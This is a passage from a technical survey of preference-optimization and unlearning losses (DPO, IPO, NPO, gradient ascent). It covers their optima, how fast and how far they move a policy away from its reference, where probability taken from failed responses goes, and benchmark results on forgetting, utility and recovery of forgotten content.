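−β · σ(βr⁻ − βr⁺) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

DPO applies the same weight to both responses. Multiplying this weight by 2/β puts it on the same scale as NPO's W, which gives 2σ(βr⁻ − βr⁺) for DPO, compared with 2σ(βr⁻) for NPO. The table uses β = 1.

| Change since the start of training | r⁺ | r⁻ | DPO weight | NPO weight |
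| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected response falls | 0 | −3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Preferred response rises | 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Both fall equally | −3 | −3 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Both fall, the preferred response further | −5 | −3 | 1.76 | 0.09 |

The two methods agree if the preferred response keeps its original probability, as NPO assumes. When the preferred response becomes more likely, DPO's weight shrinks even if the rejected response is just as likely as before. That is a drawback if the aim is to stop a dangerous rejected response from appearing at all. On the other hand, DPO's weight grows when training lowers the preferred response's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's. NPO has no corresponding signal, so a developer would have to detect the drop some other way.

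The preferred response also specifies which action the update should favor. In the running example with A preferred to B, a DPO step raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. A failure-only loss depends only on B's probability, so the policy's existing probabilities and parameters determine which other actions gain probability.

### DPO can also push without limit

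DPO has a stable optimum, unlike NPO, but only when raters disagree. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, DPO's optimum is a log-ratio difference of log(0.8/0.2)/β, or 1.39 when β is 1. If all of them prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so there is no finite optimum.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace this to the Bradley–Terry model, in which a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. That difference outweighs any finite KL penalty, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability. This holds for any value of β, so at the optimum β no longer controls the distance from the reference as intended.

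This can happen whenever the labels in the dataset are unanimous, even if people in general disagree. If 80% of people prefer A to B and three of them compare the two, all three will choose A about half the time. A pair with only one label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that in a large space of responses, many will appear only once or twice and never win, and DPO will drive their probabilities to zero based on those few comparisons.

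They demonstrated the problem with three actions, comparing each pair once. One action beat both others, and another lost to both. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put all the probability on the winner at every β they tried. They suggest that conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback suffers less because it trains a separate reward model, which fits the labels imperfectly and so gives finite rewards.

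Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), has a finite target. For one pair, the loss is

(r⁺ − r⁻ − 1/(2β))²

The IPO loss is lowest when the difference in log-ratios between the preferred and rejected responses is 1/(2β), and it rises if the difference grows beyond that. With two actions that start at 0.5 each and a rater who always prefers the same one, IPO's optimum gives the preferred action a probability of 0.62 for a β of 1 and 0.51 for a β of 10. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 in both cases.

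A loss can have a finite target without a preferred response, though. For example, (r + c)², calculated on failures alone, is lowest at a log-ratio of −c. This would prevent limitless pushing, but the problem of the threshold would remain because the developer would have to choose c without a comparison to guide the choice.

### Likelihood underdetermination

IPO limits the difference between two responses' log-ratios but doesn't fix their probabilities. Suppose β is 1 and A is preferred to B. IPO's loss is zero if the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.767, 0.133 and 0.1, and also if it gives them 0.077, 0.013 and 0.91, because A is 5.8 times as likely as B in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum if the comparisons cover every response the reference can produce, and give a three-action counterexample for when the comparisons don't. *Preference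 as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that real data almost never provide enough constraints, so IPO also fails to keep the policy from drifting away from the reference.

DPO has the same gap, because adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected actions leaves its loss unchanged. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination. For example, the earlier policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, has a DPO loss of 0.36. Changing the probabilities to 0.35, 0.02 and 0.63 lowers the loss to 0.18, even though the preferred action, A, loses more than half of its probability and C, which nobody rated, becomes the most likely action.

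A low loss at a bad policy doesn't mean that training will reach that policy. If each action has its own logit, gradient descent on this one pair always makes A more likely. In a neural network, the responses share parameters, so both can become less likely. Guo and colleagues suggest that responses start out far more likely than meaningless text, and that forgetting tends to erode this advantage. Once the gap between the responses is wide enough, DPO's weight is close to zero and training no longer restores their probabilities. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) cites several teams that saw both probabilities fall during DPO training, and constructs a case in which this happens because the policy class is restricted. In that case, DPO extrapolates high rewards to responses outside the dataset, which take probability from the preferred responses in it.

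A machine translation experiment shows what a relative target can miss. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) used professionally corrected machine translations as the preferred responses and the uncorrected versions as the rejected ones. They chose IPO because the corrected translation was always the preferred one. The table gives scores from an automatic quality measure, where higher is better.

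| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Imitation of the corrections | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| Imitation, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |

The starting model could already translate into German, and IPO alone worked as well as imitation. When translating into Russian, it often translated its instructions instead of the source text, and IPO alone helped only a little. Berger and colleagues explain that a preference loss can rank two unlikely translations correctly while leaving both unlikely. A preferred response therefore helps less than it seems to when the model rarely produces anything like it.

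Guo and colleagues found the source of the underdetermination by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. For a single pair, write d for βr⁺ − βr⁻. Then

−log σ(d) = log 2 − d/2 + K(d)

where K(d) is the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability σ(d). The term −d/2 is the linear log-ratio loss on the rejected response together with its mirror image on the preferred one, each multiplied by β/2. K(d) is a restraint, which is zero when the log-ratios are equal and grows as they separate. Setting r⁺ to zero splits NPO in the same way, into gradient ascent plus a restraint on the failure's log-ratio.

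The restraint is slightly too weak to stop the push. Its slope, σ(d) − 1/2, approaches 1/2 as d grows but never reaches it, while the push has a constant slope of 1/2. Multiplying the restraint by a factor α greater than 1 produces a finite optimum, which is at d = log 3 ≈ 1.10 when α = 2.

The restraint in ordinary DPO limits the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, but it doesn't determine their individual probabilities. Ordinary DPO calculates the restraint only for labelled pairs, although it doesn't depend on the labels. Guo and colleagues instead calculate it for every pair of possible responses, as in the version of DPO that averages over all responses. This full restraint is zero only when the policy equals the reference, and restoring it removes the underdetermination. They prove that, if an optimum exists, the ratio of policy probability to reference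 probability is the same for all unlabelled responses, higher for responses that win more often than average, and lower for those that lose more often.

If A is preferred to B, β is 1, α is 2 and the restraint weights all three actions equally, the only optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.903, 0.044 and 0.053. The policy that put 0.63 on C is no longer optimal.

The full restraint would require a sum over all possible responses, so Guo and colleagues combine the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no extra computation to calculate. This fixes the total probability of the unlabelled responses but not how it is divided among them, so some unlabelled response could still become much more likely while others become less likely.

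For long text, the hyper response has probability almost 1 under both policies, so its log-ratio is almost zero. It therefore serves as the fixed alternative that NPO assumes, except that the loss now computes its probability.

Guo and colleagues' method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can't learn from failures alone, because it subtracts the average label from each label. If every label is a failure, all the differences are zero, and the optimum is the reference policy. But with only one desired response for every 100 undesired ones, the method performed about as well as it did with balanced data.

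The table summarises the three losses for a failure that the data never show winning.

| | DPO | KTO | NPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data needed | A better and a worse response to the same prompt | Single responses with good or bad labels | Failures only |
| Role of the reference | Starting point for the difference between two responses | Starting point for each log-ratio and for the baseline | Fixed threshold for each failure |
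| Finite optimum? | No, unless some labels favour the other response | No | No |

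## How fast and how far the policy leaves the reference

A failure-only loss with no finite optimum keeps lowering the failed action's probability for as long as training runs, and the loss formula determines how quickly. The harm depends on what else changes, because a policy can almost eliminate one action while its other behaviour stays nearly the same.

### Unbounded losses, endless movement and damage

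Explanations of collapse often conflate three claims: that the loss has no lower bound, that the parameters never stop changing, and that training ruins the policy's behaviour.

The linear log-ratio loss has no lower bound, so the parameters never settle. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) makes both points about gradient ascent and excludes it from a comparison of 14 unlearning methods because it doesn't converge. For multilayer neural networks, *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that the weights and gradients can also grow without limit.

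NPO's loss is bounded below by zero but never reaches it. A softmax policy with finite logits gives every action some probability, and lowering the failed action's probability further always lowers the loss. NPO therefore has no minimizer. The lower bound slows training, but the parameters keep moving and still push the failed action's probability toward zero.

A loss with a lower bound can still damage the model. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer "No idea" to questions about unwanted facts. They first used the KL divergence from that fixed answer, which can't go below zero. The model's general response quality dropped early in training and never recovered. They attribute this to the first updates. If q is the model's probability for the next token of "No idea", the absolute values of the gradient on the logits sum to 2(1 − q), which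 is almost 2 when q is small. The term that protects other text starts with a gradient of zero, so it doesn't counteract the first large steps. Singh and colleagues switched to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL. With q at 0.001, this reduces the sum from 2.0 to 0.007, and response quality stayed stable. Their loss isn't failure-only because it has a target answer, but NPO's gradient also starts at full strength.

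### The speed for a single failure

The difference in speed is easiest to calculate for one failure. We write u for its log-ratio and treat u as if it were the parameter that training adjusts. We assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and define time t as the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Training starts at u = 0.

The linear loss has a slope of 1, so

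du/dt = −1, which gives u = −t

NPO's slope is the weight W = 2σ(βu), so

du/dt = −2/(1 + e^(−βu))

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^(−βu) and integrating gives

e^(−βu) − βu = 1 + 2βt

Once the failure is rare, the exponential is much larger than −βu. Dropping the smaller term leaves

u ≈ −(1/β) log(1 + 2βt)

This approximation overstates NPO's speed at the beginning, when NPO moves at the same speed as the linear loss. The table uses the exact equation.

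| Time t | Linear loss | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −10 | −7.9 | −2.9 |
| 100 | −100 | −29.0 | −5.3 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −52.8 | −7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −122 | −14.5 |

Doubling the training time doubles the log-ratio under the linear loss. Under NPO, each doubling eventually lowers the log-ratio by only about 0.69/β, which is 0.69 when β = 1 and 6.9 when β = 0.1. With β = 1, reaching a log-ratio of −15.2 would take about 2,000 times as long as reaching −7.6.

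Training changes a real policy's log-ratios indirectly, through its parameters. If each action in the running example has its own logit, the linear loss lowers B's log-ratio at a rate of 1.14 at the start and between 1.5 and 2 once B is rare, so the decline is still roughly a straight line. In a neural network the outputs share parameters, and the speed also depends on how strongly those parameters affect the failed action's log-ratio.

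The optimizer also matters. If W shrinks gradually for all failures at once, AdamW's rescaling of the gradient can cancel much of the slowdown. W still gives failures that have become rare less weight in the gradient than those that haven't.

### The theorem on divergence speed

Zhang and colleagues prove the same contrast for many failures at once in their Theorem 2. The model is logistic regression, a two-class classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and passes the score through a sigmoid. The theorem assumes that:

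- there are no more examples to forget than input features, and the inputs are linearly independent
- the inputs and starting weights have limited size
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is at most a small constant divided by the number of examples.

Training uses plain gradient descent with step size η, which must be at most 1 for the NPO result. After t steps on n examples, the distance from the starting model is

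Gradient ascent: about C · ηt/√n

NPO: about C · √n · log(1 + C′ηt/n)

The theorem gives upper and lower bounds of these forms, with constants C and C′ that differ between the two cases. Gradient ascent diverges linearly and NPO logarithmically. In the proof for NPO, each example's score changes by roughly (1/β) log(1 + C′ηt/n), which matches the calculation for a single failure.

Near-orthogonality makes the two results so similar. Under it, an update for one example barely changes the score of another, so each example follows its own curve. TOFU has 20 questions about each fictional author, and many share names and phrasing, so near-orthogonality is unlikely to hold there. *IMU* (2025) gives an upper bound that depends instead on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the inputs. Similar inputs make this eigenvalue larger, so the bound allows faster movement when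 the failures resemble one another.

The theorem also measures distance only by the size of the change in the scores of the examples to forget, which here are the failures. A change that affected only other inputs would count as zero. It is reasonable to expect slower movement on the failures to disturb the policy less elsewhere, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

### The cost of a clean removal

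In the running example, removing B completely while keeping A and C in their old proportion of 7 to 1 would give both a log-ratio of −log(0.8), or 0.22. Reverse KL averages the log-ratio over the trained policy's outputs, which are now only A and C, so it is also 0.22 nats. Forward KL is infinite, as it is for any policy that never chooses B.

No policy that has eliminated B can have a reverse KL below 0.22. Write q for the policy after a clean removal. For any policy π that never chooses B,

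KL(π‖ref) = −log(0.8) + KL(π‖q)

The last term is zero only if π equals q. The excess over 0.22 therefore measures how much training has changed the relative probabilities of the remaining actions.

| Policy after B is gone | A | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean removal | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.22 | infinite |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | infinite |
| Always C | 0 | 1 | 2.30 | infinite |

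Forward KL can't distinguish a clean removal from a policy that always picks C, the least likely action under the reference.

In general, removing failures with a total reference probability of m adds −log(1 − m) nats of reverse KL. This is 0.01 if the failures made up 1% of the policy's outputs, and 4.6 if they made up 99%, as they might for a passage the model had memorized. Gibberish adds far more. If a policy produces 200 tokens that each had a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the reference, the response has a log-ratio of about 2,300. A reverse KL well above −log(1 − m) is therefore a sign of side effects.

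If training removes only the failed actions, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference is zero in both directions on prompts unrelated to the failures. Any KL on these prompts is a side effect, so they give the clearest test of whether the removal was clean.

### The TOFU experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested these dynamics in 2024 by training Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat language model to forget some of TOFU's fictional authors. They trained for 10 epochs (passes through the text to forget) and averaged the results over five runs. They scored forgetting by the same comparison with a retrained model that Fan and colleagues later used for SimNPO, and treated p-values above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Reducing the probability of the true answers too far also lowers the score, because a model never trained on text about an author still assigns those answers some probability.

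When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best score at the sixth update and then fell sharply. On the 5% and 10% tasks, its score rose briefly but stayed below 0.05, then fell to almost zero. The model's general abilities also collapsed, and its answers became gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in when the score peaked, which makes it hard to stop training at that point.

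NPO's forgetting score levelled off after several epochs. On the 5% task, only the methods based on NPO scored above 0.05. The learning rate fell steadily after the first epoch, which would flatten any curve, but gradient ascent used the same schedule and still collapsed.

The KL divergence from the original model on the forgotten questions followed a similar course. On the 10% task, it exploded under gradient ascent, even with an added loss on text to retain, but under NPO it grew slowly and stabilized at a moderate level. Zhang and colleagues define this measure as reverse KL in their main text but as forward KL in the results appendix. If it is forward KL, successfully removing the targeted answers would be enough to make it large, so the gibberish is better evidence of damage than the KL curve. They advise against maximizing this divergence, which some earlier work did.

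On the 10% task, only NPO combined with a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the authors the model should remember, achieved meaningful forgetting and kept most of the model's abilities. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both scores. Raising it from 2 to 5 improved the model's abilities further but made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that a retain loss could help with forgetting. They suggest that it preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model responds much as a retrained one would. With retain weights of 5 and 12, the combination even passed the 0.05 threshold when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors.

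A model's other abilities can keep changing after its forgetting score plateaus. Zhou and colleagues measured a steep loss of abilities, also after 10 epochs of NPO on the 5% task. Even when they restricted NPO to the unwanted words and trained the model normally on the harmless ones, the KL divergence was high on the authors it was supposed to remember. The model had nothing to forget about those authors, so the divergence was a side effect, whichever direction of KL they measured.

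### Later evaluations of NPO

NPO is now a standard baseline for unlearning, but newer tests have shown that it can make a model forget too much and that its results vary considerably between set-ups.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, and gave each method 27 tuning trials. All the methods in the table below include training on text to retain. Privacy means that an outsider can't tell from the model's probabilities whether it trained on the forgotten text. The retrained model is the standard for comparison. The overall scores are harmonic means, so one poor component lowers them sharply.

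| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

(The 0.47 is the harmonic mean of the retrained model's scores for forgetting and utility.)

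NPO kept almost all of the model's utility, so the retain loss worked. But NPO forgot more than retraining would have. An unusually low probability for a text can reveal that someone deliberately removed it, which is why NPO scored only 0.06 for privacy. This is a practical drawback of a loss with no stopping point. Without the privacy score, all three methods rank above the retrained model they are meant to imitate, and gradient ascent ranks first.

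The comparison is somewhat unfair to NPO, because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings based only on forgetting and utility, which favours settings that make the model forget too much. They did this because a developer wouldn't normally have a retrained model to compare with.

*H2DF* (2026) addresses the missing stopping point by setting a target range for the loss on forgotten examples. The developer has to choose that range.

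MUSE is a benchmark in which a model has to forget news articles or books. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, ran NPO alone on the news articles, and utility fell from 55.2 to 0, as it did with gradient ascent. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, repeated the test from the same starting utility. NPO alone kept 35.6, while gradient ascent again fell to 0. NPO can therefore prevent a complete collapse, but not reliably. With a retain loss, NPO's utility was 38.6 in the earlier runs and 48.9 in the later ones.

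The choice of retained data can determine whether an agent can still do a task after unlearning. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) used NPO to make an agent forget particular trajectories, which are recorded sequences of steps for completing a task. The agent was meant to still be able to do the task another way. When the retained data came only from other tasks, its success rate on the target tasks fell from 91.54% to 1.23%. Adding alternative trajectories for the target tasks raised it to 87.85%. In this case, the agent needed positive examples to remain able to do the tasks after training lowered the probability of one way of doing them.

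### Whether forgotten content returns

A model can assign a low probability to a piece of text and still retain the underlying knowledge. One way to test for this is quantization, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of levels, such as 16 at 4 bits. If unlearning moves a weight too little to cross a rounding boundary, the quantized weight is the same as it would be without unlearning.

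Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that introduced NPO, found that quantizing a model after unlearning often brings content back. Across the methods that protected utility, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantization and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantization to 8 bits, which rounds the weights less coarsely, made little difference. The table compares their results on the news articles with those of Abitante and colleagues. The scores measure how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the real text.

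| Model | 2024 runs | 2024 runs, 4-bit | 2026 runs | 2026 runs, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 34.2 | 56.9 | 46.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 | 23.9 |

In the 2024 runs, quantization almost completely reversed the forgetting from NPO with a retain loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the very low learning rates that developers use to protect utility. Quantization didn't have this effect in the 2026 runs, although Abitante and colleagues also describe the reversal as a general problem. Larger weight changes in the later runs would explain the difference.

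Quantization also raised the utility of the 2024 model trained with NPO alone from 0 to 27.9, while the model trained with gradient ascent stayed at 0. Rounding could undo part of the damage from NPO because many of the weights were still close to their old values, so a policy's behaviour can collapse even when its parameters have moved little.

Further training can also bring content back. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), additional training on part of the forgotten material reversed NPO's effect after more than 100 steps. Any model would learn something from this material, so the useful comparison is with a model retrained without it. Dorna and colleagues made this comparison for a large collection of unlearned models and found that many regained the knowledge faster than the retrained model, which suggests that some of it had remained. Content can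 return even when the new training data don't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar sentence structure in the new and forgotten data as a cause.

Sometimes rewording the question is enough to recover a supposedly forgotten fact. Singh and colleagues asked about each fact in up to 15 paraphrases, with and without unrelated questions and answers in front, and counted it as forgotten only if every answer was wrong. After unlearning, this raised the measured share of remembered facts by up to 43% compared with asking once.

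## Where the probability taken from failures goes

A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of a failed action raises the total probability of the other outputs. The gradient of a failure-only loss determines how this increase is divided among them, even though the loss contains no term for them.

### One step on three actions

In the running example, A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each action has its own logit. The derivative of log π(B) is 1 − 0.2 for B's logit. For each other logit, it is minus that action's own probability. A step of size 1 that minimizes the linear log-ratio loss on B therefore changes the logits by

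A: +0.7, B: −0.8, C: +0.1

A's logit rises most because A is already the most likely action. The table shows the probabilities after this step and after the same kind of step against A or C.

| Penalized action | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (start) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.876 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
| A | 0.594 | 0.280 | 0.127 |
| C | 0.832 | 0.144 | 0.024 |

When the step penalizes B, C's probability falls by almost a third, although nobody labelled C as a failure. An action gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average. The average here is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.34, and C's logit rises by only 0.1. Removing B and rescaling the other two would leave A at 0.875 and C at 0.125. After one step, A has already reached 0.875, partly by taking probability from C, while B still has 0.056.

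For a small step, another action gains probability if its current probability plus that of the penalized action is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.54 in the example. This sum can never exceed the largest probability, so penalizing the most likely action raises the probability of all the others. Penalizing an unlikely failed action instead tends to concentrate probability on the most likely action.

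The spreading doesn't last if training continues. After five steps against A, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.017, 0.886 and 0.097. B overtakes A after the third step. From then on, the failed action is an unlikely one, and lowering its probability benefits B, the most likely action. C's probability peaks at 0.177 and then falls below its starting value.

With one failure, as in this example, and very small steps, NPO follows the same path as the linear loss, but more slowly. When B has fallen to 0.01, A has the same probability under both losses, and so does C. With several failures, the paths can differ because each failure has its own weight W.

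### The squeezing effect

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland studied this concentration in language models and named it the squeezing effect. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent. The effect is more severe with a large vocabulary. Suppose a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.9 and the failed token 0.001, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A step of size 1 against the failed token cuts the probability of a typical unlikely token by more than half, and only the most likely token gains probability.

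A real network also has shared parameters, so a step on one prompt changes the outputs for others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on models that refuse too much, gives a compact version of Ren and Sutherland's formula for this. In words, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the change in log-probabilities on another prompt as

−(step size) × (normalization) × (similarity) × (push)

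plus an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. The push is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training prompt. The similarity term measures how strongly a parameter change that moves those logits also moves the logits on the other prompt. Normalization subtracts the average change, as in the three-action example.

Ren and Sutherland tested this account on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on two Qwen1.5 models. Each training run used 5,000 examples from one of two preference datasets, and they tracked 14 types of response to 500 of the prompts. The types included rephrasings of the training response, answers to other questions and ungrammatical text.

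During ordinary imitation training, rephrasings first became more likely and later less likely, while ungrammatical responses became steadily less likely. Ren explains both patterns with two forces. Similarity to the training response raises the probability of some responses, and normalization lowers the probability of all others. In long DPO runs on fixed data, even the preferred responses eventually lost probability, while the model's own most likely output kept gaining it. The squeezing effect predicts this pattern, although 14 types of response are a tiny sample of the possible ones.

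This effect makes unlikely failures risky training data. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind NPO) examines it in vision-language models, which take both images and text. Preference datasets for these models often contain "easy negatives", such as captions so wrong that the model would almost never write them. DPO pushes less on a pair once it has separated it well, but the team argues that the push weakens too slowly. For example, when the sigmoid of the scaled difference in log-ratios is 0.8, the push is still 40% of its starting strength.

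Their remedy multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a "cooling weight", a sigmoid of the model's average log-probability per token on that response. The weight is close to zero for captions to which the model already assigns very low probability. They also added a gentler first stage of imitation training. The table compares results for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. CIDEr measures how closely captions match human ones, and MMMU and MMBench are sets of questions about images.

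| Training | CIDEr (COCO captions) | MMMU | MMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 128.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| Imitation only | 136.5 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| Two stages with cooling weight | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |

Zhang, Cai and colleagues credit the cooling weight with most of the improvement, based on tests in which they removed parts of the method. The figures in the table don't separate the weight's effect from that of the new first stage. They also measure task performance, which could improve for reasons other than less squeezing.

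NPO has no equivalent protection at the start of training, when W is 1 even for a failure that was already extremely unlikely. The cooling weight depends only on the current probability, so for that failure it would be near zero from the first step.

### Likelihood displacement

Probability doesn't always go to the favourite. A language model turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of its own, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. If training changes only the hidden vector, a step against B moves it by

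(average output vector, weighted by probability) − (B's output vector)

This lowers the logit of any token whose output vector is similar to B's. If the output vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, the result is the same as in the first table, and A has more than 0.999 of the probability after ten steps. Now suppose A and B have similar vectors, with an inner product of 0.9, and C's vector is still orthogonal to both.

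| Steps against B | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.711 | 0.175 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.087 | 0.252 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.979 |

Training has reduced the probability of A, initially the most likely action, to almost zero, along with that of B, the failed action. Nearly all the probability has moved to the action that was initially least likely. If A was the correct action, training has made the policy much worse, but the loss on B doesn't show this because it falls throughout training.

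*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) found a similar problem in models trained with DPO, where preferred responses become less likely even though the DPO loss falls. The paper calls this "likelihood displacement" and describes it as benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiments, they trained each model on one prompt at a time to prefer one answer to another. Each prompt contained a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in a single token. They measured the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability for each prompt and averaged these drops over ten prompts.

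| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred answer | Among the tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |

Only the last case is benign, because "yes" means the same as "Yes". Earlier explanations attributed such shifts in probability to limited model capacity or interactions between many examples, but neither is likely to matter much when training uses a single prompt with one-token answers.

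Razin and colleagues attribute the result to the tokens' output vectors. When each response is a single token, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share, and the remainder can point towards a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

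For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter as well. The team's similarity score, CHES, adds up the hidden vectors along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They tested it by running DPO on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, the preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, as predicted. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the losses.

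They then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and DPO trained it to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding imitation of the preferred responses did too, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more.

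Failure-only training could have the same problem if some failures, such as a clumsy refusal with a thumbs-down label, resemble responses worth keeping. Unlike DPO, the loss would not directly raise the probability of a better refusal. A developer also couldn't calculate CHES from failures alone, because the score compares each failure with a preferred response.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues that an unlikely rejected response can dominate the DPO loss because the logarithm is steepest near zero. In the paper's experiments, probability also shifted to responses outside the dataset.

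Cho and colleagues limit the rejected response's influence by replacing its probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. When the two are weighted equally, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability. For a single pair, they prove that the preferred response then keeps at least half its original probability if the loss falls at every step.

That guarantee depends on having a preferred response. When the policy and the reference have equal shares in the mixture, the gradient of the mixture's logarithm on the rejected response has a weight of π/(π + ref), which is half of NPO's W when β is 1. Applied only to failures, the mixture would therefore give NPO's gradient at half strength. This would slow the push away from failed responses without directing the probability toward better responses.

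### Endpoint probing

The squeezing effect is a claim about single training steps. Wang and colleagues tried to determine whether it also predicts the outcome of a whole training run, using a method called endpoint probing.

They first train a model to the end and have it answer a set of held-out prompts, always picking the most likely token. They call these answers endpoints. At each checkpoint saved during training, they then calculate the gradient of the training loss and the gradient of the prediction loss on the endpoints. The score is the inner product of these gradients. A positive score predicts that the next update will make the endpoints more likely, and a negative score predicts the opposite.

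Because gradients add up, the DPO gradient can be split into a positive part, which raises the probability of preferred responses, and a negative part, which lowers the probability of rejected ones. Each part can then be scored separately at the same checkpoint, whereas tracking the probabilities of responses would show only the combined effect. The score is an approximation, but it correlated almost perfectly with the real effect of one update in checks on DPO and on PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on the model's own fresh responses.

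Wang and colleagues ran NPO without a retain loss on the 5% TOFU task, using Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They trained each model for 70 updates with a β of 0.1 and probed it every ten updates. The endpoints were the final models' answers to rephrased questions about the authors to be forgotten. Scores were positive at the checkpoints for both models. They call this stable target shaping, meaning that training steadily favours particular answers even though the data contain only answers to avoid.

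The scores should be positive on average when a single loss drives the run, because a final model will usually give its own answers a higher probability than the starting model did. The consistent direction throughout the run is more informative. A positive score also doesn't measure quality, since a run that steadily approaches gibberish would have one too.

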